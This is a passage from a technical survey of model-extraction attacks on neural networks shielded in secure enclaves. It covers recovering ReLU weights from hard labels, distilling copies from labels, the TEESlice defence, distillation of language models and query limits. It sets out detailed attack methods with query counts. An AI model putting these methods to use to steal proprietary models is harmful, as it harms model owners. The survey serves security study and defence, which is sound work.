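The two hidden neurons from the earlier examples can illustrate the attack, with a new last layer that adds their outputs:

S = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂ − 6)

The enclave returns "low" if S is below 11, "medium" if it is between 11 and 25, and "high" if it is above 25. A classifier with logits 0, S − 11 and 2S − 36 gives the same labels.

The attacker picks four values of x₁, searches upward from a low input each time, and records where the label changes to medium.

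| x₁ | −7 | −3 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ at the change | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The first two points lie on the line x₁ + 4x₂ = 17 and the last two on 2x₁ + x₂ = 6. These lines meet at (1, 4), and a further search confirms that the boundary passes through that point. The boundary between medium and high has a similar bend at (3, 7).

Both bends come from the first neuron, so its switching line passes through both points. That line is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 = 0, which gives the neuron's signature. Farther to the right, the two boundaries bend again, at about (2.57, 0.86) and (6.57, −0.14). The line through those points, x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 = 0, is the second neuron's switching line.

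The attacker still has to find out which side of its line the first neuron is active on. To the left of (1, 4), the boundary is x₁ + 4x₂ = 17, and its coefficients (1, 4) are the second neuron's weights. To the right, the coefficients are proportional to (4, 2), which is the sum of the two neurons' weights, (3, −2) + (1, 4). The first neuron is therefore active only on the right.

This example leaves out one difficulty. Any two points lie on a line, so an attacker with four bends could pair them wrongly and infer neurons that don't exist. With two inputs, the attacker needs a third bend on the same line to confirm a match.

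### From two inputs to hundreds

In a larger network, the attacker describes each flat piece of the boundary by its normal, the direction at right angles to it. Starting from a point on the boundary, they change one input coordinate slightly, which moves the point off the boundary, and use binary search to find how much a second coordinate must change to bring it back. The two changes give the ratio between the corresponding components of the normal. The attacker repeats this for each remaining coordinate.

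More inputs make it easier to group the bends by neuron. A first-layer neuron with 784 inputs has 784 weights and a bias, so its signature consists of 784 unknown ratios. At one of its bends, the normals on the two sides, suitably scaled, differ by a multiple of the neuron's weights. The weights are therefore a linear combination of the two normals, and the bend's position then fixes the bias, which leaves one unknown ratio. A second bend of the same neuron determines that ratio and provides 782 further equations as a check. Two bends from different neurons almost never satisfy these equations.

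After recovering the first layer's signatures and signs, the attacker can calculate that layer's output at every remaining bend. Using those outputs as inputs, the attacker recovers the second layer with the same steps. A neuron that is inactive at a bend outputs zero there, so that bend gives no information about the weights attached to it. The attacker therefore needs enough bends for each neuron in the previous layer to be active at one or more of them.

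The method should also work when the network rounds only its final output, because the attacker can treat any jump in the rounded score as a decision boundary between two classes. In principle, it therefore extends to the coarse settings at which Noman and colleagues' step-spacing attack failed, although they did not test it.

### From exponential to polynomial time

Chen and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2024. The attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is a single linear function for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. In the example, the piece of boundary where only the second neuron is active gives that neuron's weights directly. They showed that n + 1 well-chosen patterns are enough to recover a network with n neurons.

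However, a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible patterns, and the attack must also match each piece of the boundary to the pattern that produced it. For k hidden layers, the estimated computation is about n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and about 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. The estimated number of queries also contains a factor of 2ⁿ. The attack handles only networks with a single output score, and so only two classes.

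*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024, presented at Eurocrypt 2025) removed the exponential search and allowed any number of classes. The attack groups bends and recovers signatures as described above. Its main innovation is a faster way to find the signs.

Suppose the attacker takes a step away from a bend that changes the target neuron's value by ε. In a layer of d neurons, the same step changes each of the other values by roughly ε/√d, so the combined size of those changes (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about ε. On the active side, the target's own change raises the total to about √2 × ε. On the inactive side, ReLU removes the target's change, so the total stays at about ε. The values in later layers should therefore change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side, and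 a later neuron should switch sooner there.

The attacker can measure this without seeing any scores by walking along the boundary in both directions until a later neuron causes the next bend. The direction with the shorter walk gets a vote as the active side. In Carlini and colleagues' measurements, later neurons changed on average only about 1.2 times as fast on the active side as on the inactive side, and single votes were often wrong. For 99% confidence, the attacker needs about 1,000 votes if 55% of them are right, or about 100 if 65% are right.

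### The million-parameter result

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers, and 935,370 parameters. It classified 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for this simple type of network. Guessing the signs by brute force would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

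They report recovering all the parameters, usually to at least 18 bits of precision. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with GPU support, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. Every sign was correct, although 13 neurons in the middle layers needed a second run.

But an outsider with only labels could not have repeated the experiment as they ran it. They took several shortcuts to save time:

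| Step | Shortcut in the CIFAR-10 experiment |
|---|---|
| Measuring normals for the signatures | Calculated them from the network's own weights |
| Grouping bends by neuron | Left out the computing time, which they put at weeks for a simple version |
| Moving to the next layer | Assumed perfect recovery of all earlier layers |
| Finding signs | Supplied the bends and their normals in advance |

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* adds that the sign test used the network's internal state to detect neuron switches. The walk is hard to carry out with labels alone because small errors in a normal can look like a bend, large steps can skip a neuron, and the attacker has to measure a new normal close to the old piece of boundary after every irrelevant bend. The experiment is good evidence that each part of the method works, but it isn't a complete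 attack.

An updated version of the paper added a complete label-only attack. Its target had 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the team built it instead of training it. They made the weight vectors within each hidden layer perpendicular to each other and adjusted the biases so that every neuron was active on about half of the inputs. Both choices make the signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

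### Neurons that almost never switch

The method needs at least two bends for every neuron, but Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some neurons in deep networks hardly ever produce one.

A second-layer neuron might compute p = 2z₁ + z₂ + 1, where z₁ and z₂ are outputs of ReLU neurons. ReLU outputs are never negative, so p is always at least 1 and the neuron is always on. Ito and colleagues call such neurons "persistent" and neurons that are always off "dead". They also use both terms for neurons that switch so rarely that an attacker is unlikely to observe a switch.

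Researchers trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and measured how often each neuron was active on random inputs. For the neurons in each layer that were closest to always on or always off, the chance of observing the rarer state fell exponentially with depth. In a separate test, they collected a million bends, the points where a neuron switches on or off, and found that each neuron's share was roughly proportional to how often it switched. An attacker who tries to find bends for every neuron may therefore need a number of queries that grows exponentially with network depth.

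Missing a dead neuron does little harm because it contributes nothing to the output, but a persistent neuron affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer, the signatures they recovered in the tenth pointed in slightly wrong directions. Collecting more bends reduced this error only up to a point. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

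Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, relies on the fact that ReLU doesn't change the value of a neuron that is always on. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes 4p + r − 9, where p = 2z₁ + z₂ + 1 is the persistent neuron's output and r is an ordinary neuron's output. Substituting for p gives 8z₁ + 4z₂ + r − 5. The attacker collects bends of this later neuron and solves for its dependence on r, z₁ and z₂ together. The coefficients 8 and 4 give the persistent neuron's weights, 2 and 1, up to scale. Its bias merges with the later neuron's bias, so the copy doesn't need a separate value for it.

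If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker recovers only mixtures of their weights. The copy can use any set of mixtures that spans the same space, as long as it leaves out the ReLU for those neurons. In tests with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in one layer, the recovered space matched the true one to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. Grouping the bends is harder, because r depends on z₁ and z₂ and the equations overlap. The attacker has to compare three or four bends at a time instead of two.

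Whether the attack takes polynomial time depends on what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues' claim holds if every neuron switches reasonably often, and they acknowledge that the attack can fail on unusual networks. Ito and colleagues argue convincingly that deep trained networks break this condition. But their own remedy makes the objection much less important in practice, since a copy can be wrong about a neuron's rare state and still match the original on nearly every input. If n persistent and m dead neurons each leave their usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is right with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. An attacker who wants agreement on every possible input still needs exponential time, and can't reach that goal at all through neurons that truly never switch.

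Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the one they criticize as theoretical because both assume the attacker can locate bends without error.

### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026 the same three researchers presented a complete label-only attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, it is the first such attack on trained deep networks of this type.

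They replaced the walk along the boundary with a calculation on bends the attacker already has. The boundary's normal includes a share of the target neuron's weights on the active side of a bend, as (4, 2) includes (3, −2) in the small example, but not on the inactive side. Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions, so the weights should line up more strongly with the active-side normal than with the inactive-side one, either along it or against it. One bend is weak evidence, but about 50 are usually enough to determine the sign. The method also corrects for the tendency of trained neurons' weights to point in similar directions.

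In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, both methods used exact normals and the same 50 bends per neuron. The new method correctly identified 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5, and a further check corrected the other four. Walking along the boundary correctly identified 337, not far above the 255 expected from guessing.

Measurement errors cause further problems in a real attack. Two bends on the same flat piece of boundary share that piece's normal, which the attacker can mistake for a neuron's weights. Bends from a later layer can fit together by coincidence. To test a suspicious signature, the attacker predicts where else the corresponding neuron should bend the boundary and checks there. If a neuron in the previous layer was off at every bend collected for the target neuron, the attacker searches for new bends where it is on. If there are none, the attacker uses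 cross-layer extraction to find the missing weight.

The targets had 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, which comes to about 14,000 parameters.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Time to compute signatures | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 25 s | 98.477% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 2 min 32 s | 100.000% |
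| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 1 h 6 min | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 47 min | 99.744% |

Finding the signs took less than two minutes for each of the four-layer networks and required no extra queries. The running times don't include collecting the bends, which accounted for nearly all the queries, at about 265,000 per bend. At a thousand queries per second, collecting them would take about two months for four layers and more than three years for six.

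The attack recovered every neuron except a few that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. With each weight vector scaled to length 1, the largest error in any hidden neuron was less than 0.00001.

The agreement figures come from 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, not from pictures of digits or clothes. A neuron that is almost always off on noise may be on for real pictures, so agreement on those could be lower. Numerical error probably explains the lowest figure, 98.477%, because the attack missed none of that network's 64 hidden neurons.

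By comparison, the 2020 attack on exact outputs needed about three million queries for a network of 100,000 parameters. Withholding the scores therefore greatly increased the number of queries needed, although the label-only targets were also deeper.

### Faster grouping and convolutional networks

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the grouping step that the CIFAR-10 experiment left out of its timing. The original check compares two bends by computing the rank of a large matrix, and the attacker may have to compare billions of pairs.

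One replacement method uses only the four normals of the two bends. If both bends come from the same neuron, its weights are a combination of each pair of normals, so the four normals span only three dimensions instead of four. The other method calculates an approximate signature from each bend separately and groups two bends if their signatures are nearly parallel, which takes one dot product to check. For 2,000 bends, this method reduced the grouping time from 847 hours to about a minute.

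Chen and colleagues also attacked convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image. The first layer of LeNet-5, a classic digit classifier, has 4,704 neurons but only six kernels of 25 weights each. Bends from different neurons can therefore provide information about the same kernel, so the attack groups bends by kernel instead of by neuron.

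Many such networks follow each convolution with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. This creates a second kind of bend, where two values tie for the largest. There, the attacker recovers the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, which still gives equations for the kernel's weights.

The table shows the results they obtained with labels alone.

| Target | Part recovered | Queries | Hours | Largest weight error |
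|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 64 neurons | Layer 1, signatures | 21 million | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Same network | Layer 2, signatures | 1.8 billion | 4.22 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Same network | Layer 3, 26 of 64 signatures | 4.9 billion | 6.58 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Small convolutional network | Both convolutional layers | 342 million | 1.46 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| LeNet-5 with max pooling | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.65 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

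An earlier label-only attack by Sun and colleagues targeted a LeNet-5 that uses average pooling instead of max pooling. It recovered the second convolutional layer using 5.4 billion queries in about 191 hours, with errors of up to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

An attack that reads the raw outputs of the max-pooling LeNet-5 used 164 million queries. Withholding the scores raised that number only about 13-fold, and the label-only attack recovered the weights more accurately. However, the two convolutional layers contain only 2,550 kernel weights, and the reported results don't cover the fully connected layers after them.

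Chen and colleagues also attacked a network with the same layer sizes as the CIFAR-10 target, using its internal gradients to find the bends. From 100,000 bends, they recovered the first layer's signatures in 6.36 hours and 238 of the second layer's 256 signatures in 4.17 hours. They estimate that the original grouping method would have taken about 826,000 hours (94 years) for the first layer alone.

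### Architecture, inputs and precision

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, removed this assumption for convolutional layers. They consider the problem already solved for fully connected networks, where the attacker needs only the layer sizes. In a convolutional layer, the vectors recovered from bends are zero outside the neuron's input patch. A 5-by-5 patch of nonzero values means a 5-by-5 kernel, and the distance between neighboring patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. A vector made of two overlapping patches indicates max pooling, and one with no zeros indicates a fully connected layer. Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels, with only a few extra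 queries, so keeping the architecture secret is weak protection.

The attacks also assume that the attacker can send any input, including negative numbers and tiny fractions. Someone who can only submit ordinary images can't do this, since pixel values are whole numbers in a fixed range. A device owner who writes tensors directly to the enclave can, unless the enclave checks their range and origin.

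High-precision arithmetic may be the hardest assumption to satisfy on real devices. The 16-bit rounding that hampers attacks using scores also limits how finely an attacker can search for the boundary, and it means the boundary is no longer exactly flat between bends. The networks attacked in published work are also small, and most use ReLU. Qi and colleagues' label-only attacks cover several other activation functions, but not GELU or SiLU.

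### What labels cannot determine

Labels depend only on which logit is highest. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged, even if the amount added varies with the input. No number of label queries can distinguish networks that differ only in these ways.

In the small example, an attacker can't tell the logits 0, S − 11 and 2S − 36 from 0, 10S − 110 and 20S − 360, which are ten times as large. The copy's labels are right in both cases, but its confidence may be wrong. Logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, while logits of 20 and 10 give it more than 99.99%. An attacker who needs meaningful confidence scores would have to calibrate the copy on examples with known answers.

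The attacker also learns nothing about a neuron that doesn't affect the decision boundary, which Carlini and colleagues list among the cases where their attack fails. Such a neuron may still change the scores, so its weights stay secret only because the enclave returns labels instead of scores. The attacker's copy can give the same labels as the original without those weights.

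## Distilling a shielded model from its labels

Recovering weights from labels takes billions of queries, even for small networks. An attacker who only wants a working copy can instead train a surrogate on the labels, and a few hundred labels may be enough if part of the model runs outside the enclave. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the exposed layers help by attacking one published design from each of their five kinds of partition and comparing the resulting copies with those of a model that ran entirely inside the enclave. In every case the attacker received labels but no scores.

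Phone apps seem to return only labels. Zhang and colleagues checked the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight tasks, such as reading text, recognizing speech and tracking faces. All 24 entries, which cover 20 different apps because some appear under several tasks, returned only a label. Apps can therefore manage without displaying scores, but the scores aren't necessarily secret, because a phone's owner can read them from memory if the app computes them outside an enclave.

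### Building the surrogate

The attacker has a public pre-trained model and may send queries numbering less than 1% of the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, each have 50,000 training images, so the limit is 500 queries. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the architecture from the exposed layers and the model's replies, and picks a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
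2. The attacker copies every exposed weight into the matching place in the public model. Only the shielded parts keep their public values.
3. The attacker queries the protected model and trains the surrogate on the labels.

Against the design that disguises its exposed layers, the attacker has to undo the disguise before the second step. Zhang and colleagues did this with the help of the public model.

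The second step contributes most to the attack's success. Suppose the enclave holds only the last layer of ResNet18. For CIFAR-10, that layer turns 512 numbers into ten scores, so it has 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million weights and biases. The exposed layers already turn each image into the right 512 numbers, so the attacker only needs the labels to train the surrogate's last layer. If the whole network is shielded, the attacker has to adapt all 11 million weights with the same few hundred labels.

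This attack doesn't use the exposed activations. A device owner could also record the 512 numbers that enter the enclave with each query and fit the last layer to them directly. The results below may therefore understate what an owner can do.

### How good the copies were

The table gives the surrogates' accuracy for four combinations of model and data. STL-10 has ten classes of larger images, and UTKFace has photographs of faces in four classes. The last column divides each surrogate's accuracy by that of the surrogate made from the fully shielded model, then averages the results over 12 combinations.

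| Inside the enclave | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | VGG16, UTKFace | AlexNet, STL-10 | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.91% | 81.63% | 91.51% | 76.55% | 4.28 |
| Last layer | 87.55% | 70.11% | 87.60% | 75.17% | 3.92 |
| First four layers | 93.94% | 78.01% | 89.60% | 69.06% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights, and ReLU layers | 89.92% | 74.84% | 90.28% | 73.67% | 3.91 |
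| Random 20% of layers | 92.61% | 79.28% | 87.30% | 37.60% | 3.76 |
| Nonlinear layers, with the linear ones disguised | 91.58% | 78.51% | 91.14% | 35.98% | 4.28 |
| Everything | 19.88% | 15.41% | 45.46% | 15.26% | 1.00 |

The paper's introduction gives a narrower range of 3.76 to 3.92 for the partitions, compared with 4.24 with no protection. But in its results table, the fifth design did no better on average than leaving the model unprotected.

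The multiples are less informative than the accuracies because they depend on how close the baseline is to guessing. On UTKFace, the copy of the fully shielded VGG16 was about as accurate as always guessing the most common class, and no attack could have scored much more than twice as high. On CIFAR-100, the multiple can exceed 6.

Under the five partitions, the copies also agreed closely with the originals. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, their fidelity was between 88.97% and 98.24%, compared with 20.16% when the whole model was shielded. When Zhang and colleagues used the copies to design doctored images, at least 99.73% of the images fooled the original under four of the five partitions, but only 9.12% did under full shielding.

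*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to five models and 20 combinations. The partitions' average multiples ranged from 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 with no protection. A few individual results look like strong protection, but one of them seems more likely to reflect a failed training run than an effective defense. Shielding the largest 1% of weights held the copy of ResNet34 to 14.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the same design let the copy reach 74.68% on CIFAR-100, which is a harder task.

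### How much the enclave would have to hold

The obvious remedy is to shield more of the network. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the shielded part until the copy was about as poor as one made from a fully shielded model. The table shows how much of the network's computation had to run in the enclave to achieve this. The fifth design is an exception because the size of its shielded part can't be adjusted.

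| Shielded part | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, STL-10 | ResNet18, UTKFace | VGG16, CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 100% | 39.44% | 37.46% | 100% | 82.13% |
| First layers | 100% | 100% | 38.55% | 100% | 94.88% |
| Largest weights | 81.18% | 100% | 61.48% | 87.43% | 90.60% |
| Random middle layers | 100% | 84.31% | 100% | 100% | 95.42% |

At these sizes there is little reason to split the model. Zhang and colleagues say the enclave is about 30 times slower than a GPU, so running 82% of the computation there would take only about a sixth less time than running all of it there, before counting data transfers.

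The share of computation that must be shielded also varies too much to predict. AlexNet needs 39% shielded for one dataset and 100% for another, so a vendor would have to attack each new model to find a safe setting.

### TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the vendor training the model before deciding what to shield. The vendor starts from a public model and trains it on private data, which changes weights in every layer, so any exposed layer reveals some of the results of that training.

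TEESlice divides the model before training. A public model, called the backbone, keeps its original weights throughout. The vendor adds small extra layers, called slices, that link nearby backbone layers, and trains only these on the private data. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies. The vendor also uses training to determine how much each slice matters. It then removes the least important slices a few at a time, retraining after each round, and keeps the smallest version whose accuracy is within 1% of the original model's.

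On the device, the enclave runs the slices and the backbone's activation functions, and the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, so everything exposed on the GPU is already public. An earlier system, eNNclave, also used a public backbone but put private weights only in the last layer. Its accuracy fell by 34% on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Spreading small slices through the network avoids most of that loss.

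TEESlice still has to hide the activations. If an owner could read the combined output of the backbone and a slice, they could subtract the backbone's part, which anyone can compute, and recover a linear slice by regression. The enclave therefore adds a fresh mask to everything it sends to the GPU. Reviewers of the paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues replied that the vendor could send a new batch whenever masks ran low. The stored-mask attack shows why the enclave shouldn't combine old masks to make new ones.

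On average, 4.95% of the computation ran in the enclave. On a desktop computer with an SGX enclave, ResNet18 processed 7.67 images per second when fully shielded, 47 to 65 with TEESlice, and 289 with no protection. These timings exclude mask preparation.

The reported average speedup over full shielding, 18.37 times, is inflated because part of it comes from switching to a faster model. TEESlice used ResNet18 as its backbone in every test, so a "protected VGG16" was a ResNet18 with slices trained for the same task, and VGG16 is much slower to begin with. When the original model was also ResNet18, the speedup was between 6 and 8.5 times.

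The same comparison weakens the claim that TEESlice does not reduce accuracy. ResNet18 fell from 95.47% to 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100. Both losses are larger than the 1% that the pruning is supposed to allow. Some other models improved, partly because the backbone was better than the network it replaced.

The copies of TEESlice models were poor. For ResNet18, they scored 31.40% on CIFAR-10 and 10.90% on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.88% and 15.41% for copies of the fully shielded model. On average, copies of TEESlice models scored 1.23 times as high as copies of fully shielded models, a far lower multiple than for any other partition.

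It isn't clear whether the remaining difference is real. In one test, the attackers copied the TEESlice version of ResNet18 using two surrogates that should both have been ordinary ResNet18 networks, but one scored 18.33% on CIFAR-100 and the other 7.78%. With so few labels, the results vary too much for a gap of a few points to show a real difference. The difference could still be real, because a model whose private part is small may be easier to learn from labels, particularly for an attacker who knows where the slices are.

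### Is label-only access the best possible protection?

Zhang and colleagues treat a fully shielded model that returns only labels as the upper limit of what a partition can achieve. This is right for partitions, because moving layers out of the enclave can only give the attacker more information, and a useful classifier has to return at least a label.

However, copies of the fully shielded models were bad mainly because the attackers had so few labels, so the protection weakens as attackers collect more. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 500 labels carry at most about 1,660 bits, roughly 200 bytes. The enclave designs don't limit how many labels can be collected. At 7.67 images per second, the owner of a fully shielded ResNet18 can collect 500 labels in about a minute and 30,000 in about 65 minutes. At TEESlice's speed on CIFAR-10, 30,000 labels take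 eight minutes.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 query budgets, from 50 to 30,000, to see whether TEESlice would protect a model less well than full shielding at larger budgets. They found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.81). This supports the claim that the exposed backbone leaks no information, but it doesn't mean that either model is hard to copy with 30,000 labels.

Other experiments show how much the baseline can vary. Each ratio below is the accuracy of the original model, or of a copy with its exact weights, divided by the accuracy of a copy trained without access to any private weights.

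| Experiment | Original or exact weights | Copy without private weights | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 95.91% | 19.88% | 4.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues, average of ten combinations | 91.11% | 62.51% | 1.5 |
| Tang and colleagues, 256 object classes | 85.67% | 75.81% | 1.1 |

Zhou and colleagues allowed the attacker a similarly small share of labeled data, but their targets were transformers, the kind of network used in language models, and the copies started out much better. In Tang and colleagues' ModelGuard experiments, attackers used labels for tens of thousands of images, and the copy was only ten percentage points less accurate than the original classifier. These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the query budget, but they show that a copy with 20% accuracy shouldn't be treated as the normal result of label-only access.

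Withholding scores helps, but how much depends on the task. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the best copy's fidelity by about 10 percentage points for the 256 object classes and 22 for bird species. Bird species look alike, and an attacker can see from the scores which ones the classifier treats as similar. This may explain why labels are a poorer substitute there.

### Combining distillation with weight recovery

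Distillation needs few queries but gives a rough copy, while cryptanalytic extraction is precise but may miss neurons. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine the two. Its method recovers as many neurons as it can from bends in the decision boundary and puts them into a new network. It then searches for the neurons' signs and estimates their biases from the bends. After that, it fits the output layer to labels by logistic regression and trains the remaining weights on labels while keeping the recovered weights fixed.

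The largest targets were two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same layer sizes as the one in Carlini and colleagues' label-only experiment. One used ReLU and the other leaky ReLU.

| | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons recovered | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 |
| Accuracy of the original | 51.79% | 51.18% |
| Accuracy of the combined copy | 46.60% | 46.60% |
| Fidelity, distillation alone | 50.33% | 52.86% |
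| Fidelity, combined method | 56.40% | 58.29% |

The combined method improved fidelity by 5 to 6 percentage points, in a single run on each network, but the copies still matched the originals on little more than half of the images. Wrong signs were probably a large part of the problem. On average, only about 53% of the recovered neurons in a layer had the right sign, when guessing would give 50%. Because a neuron with the wrong sign switches on for the wrong inputs, recovering 97% of the neurons' directions was of limited use.

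An outsider with only labels couldn't have carried out the attack as tested, because its extraction stages read the target's gradients, hidden activations and true weights, as Biswas and colleagues acknowledge. On a smaller ReLU network, turning off one of these shortcuts reduced the number of recovered neurons from 142 to 24 out of 256. The comparison with distillation is uneven because the distilled copies were trained on labels alone.

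Some of that help would be available on a split model. If the first layers run outside the enclave, the owner knows their weights and can calculate the activations that enter the shielded block. But the owner wouldn't have gradients from inside the block, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a split model.

The six smaller targets were classifiers trained on artificial data, and most were too easy to copy to show a difference between the methods. On four of them, the combined copy and the distilled copy both agreed with the original on every evaluation input. Here too, most of the combined copy's success came from the labels. For example, its fidelity to one network with 256 hidden neurons rose from 14.34% to 100% when the method fitted the output layer.

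Fidelity on these networks also depends heavily on the inputs. Biswas and colleagues tested the copies on random inputs as well, half spread evenly over the range of the data and half drawn from a wider bell curve. A distilled copy that matched the 256-neuron ReLU network perfectly on ordinary data agreed with it on only 33.38% of these inputs, and the combined copy agreed on 43.35%. For the CIFAR-10 ReLU network, the figures were 21.73% and 33.65%. An attacker who doesn't know what data the model was built for may therefore use many queries on inputs that do little to train the surrogate for the real task.

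High fidelity doesn't show that the attacker has the weights, either. In another test, Biswas and colleagues replaced the part of the sign search that used the target's true weights. The search then made only 46% of its sign decisions correctly, but after training on labels, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.66% of inputs on average.

### Language models and generated text

Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack on BART, a language model, using three tasks in which the model chooses between two answers.

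| Protection | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.55% | 85.05% | 66.79% |
| TEESlice | 50.92% | 68.64% | 46.93% |
| Everything shielded | 50.92% | 68.87% | 48.38% |

TEESlice again matches full shielding, but mainly because the copied models learned little in either case. A copy that labeled every sentence positive would score 50.92% on the sentiment task's standard validation set, where 444 of the 872 sentences are positive. A stronger attack might have shown a difference between the two defenses.

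For larger language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA adapters as the slices. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices that the vendor trains alongside a frozen public weight matrix. The enclave holds the adapters, and the GPU holds the public matrices.

Attention is harder to offload, because it multiplies two activations together instead of multiplying an activation by a fixed weight matrix. If the enclave masks the activations q and k with r and s, the GPU computes

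(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs.

The enclave can prepare rs in advance, but qs and rk depend on the user's text. Computing them takes as much work as computing qk, so the mask saves no work. Li and colleagues therefore replace some attention layers with a simpler kind that uses only fixed weights. This kind is less accurate, so training determines which layers can do without ordinary attention.

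None of these defenses hides the text a model writes, so an attacker can train on it. Each token is a label for the text before it. With a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens, that label can carry up to 16.6 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a ten-class label. Saini and colleagues measured 18.6 tokens per second for a shielded LLaMA-3 8B, a rate at which one device would produce about 1.6 million labeled tokens a day. The BART tests provide little evidence of how good a copy trained on such text would be, because they used short classification tasks with single-label replies.

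Generated text can also reveal more than the top choice. If the model always picks the likeliest token, each reply is a true label-only response. Most chat systems instead pick tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so an attacker can estimate those probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the results. If a token has a 20% chance of coming first, 10,000 repeats would give that figure to within about 0.4 percentage points. To return only labels, an enclave therefore has to turn off random sampling or always give the same reply to the same prompt.

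## Limiting the number of queries

Every attack described so far relies on repeated queries to the enclave. A limit on queries leaves each reply exact and doesn't affect honest users until they reach it. It protects the weights only if the attack needs more queries than an honest user does, which depends heavily on what the enclave returns.

### What the published attacks needed

The table collects query counts from earlier sections and adds one for a distillation campaign against a commercial language model. That count comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses the Chinese company MiniMax of using Anthropic's Claude models to train its own.

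| Target | Output seen | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with 4,096 inputs | Exact outputs | 4,097 | All weights and biases |
| One layer of LLaMA-3 8B behind stored masks (Saini and colleagues) | Masked activations | 14,346 | The layer's secret order |
| ReLU network, 4,020 parameters (Carlini and colleagues) | One 64-bit number | 370,000 | Outputs within 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ReLU network, 100,480 parameters (Carlini and colleagues) | One 64-bit number | 3 million | Outputs within 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
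| ReLU network, 3,281 parameters (Noman and colleagues) | One number, rounded at N = 32, 20 or 18 | 7.7 to 12.2 million | Copies with 11 to 35% error |
| Same network | One number, rounded at N = 16, 8 or 4 | 31.5 to 47.8 million | No useful copy |
| First of four 64-neuron layers (Chen and colleagues) | Label | 21 million | Signatures |
| Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 (Chen and colleagues) | Label | 2.1 billion | Weights of both layers |
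| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*) | Label | 5.3 billion | At least 98% label agreement |
| ResNet18 with only the last layer shielded (Zhang and colleagues) | Label | 500 | Copy with 87.55% accuracy |
| Claude, MiniMax campaign (Anthropic) | Generated text | Over 13 million exchanges | Training data for another model |

A rate limit turns these counts into waiting times.

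| Queries | At 100 a second | At 1 a second | At 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 seconds | 8 minutes | 12 hours |
| 4,097 | 41 seconds | 68 minutes | 4 days |
| 14,346 | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours | 2 weeks |
| 3 million | 8 hours | 34 days | 8 years |
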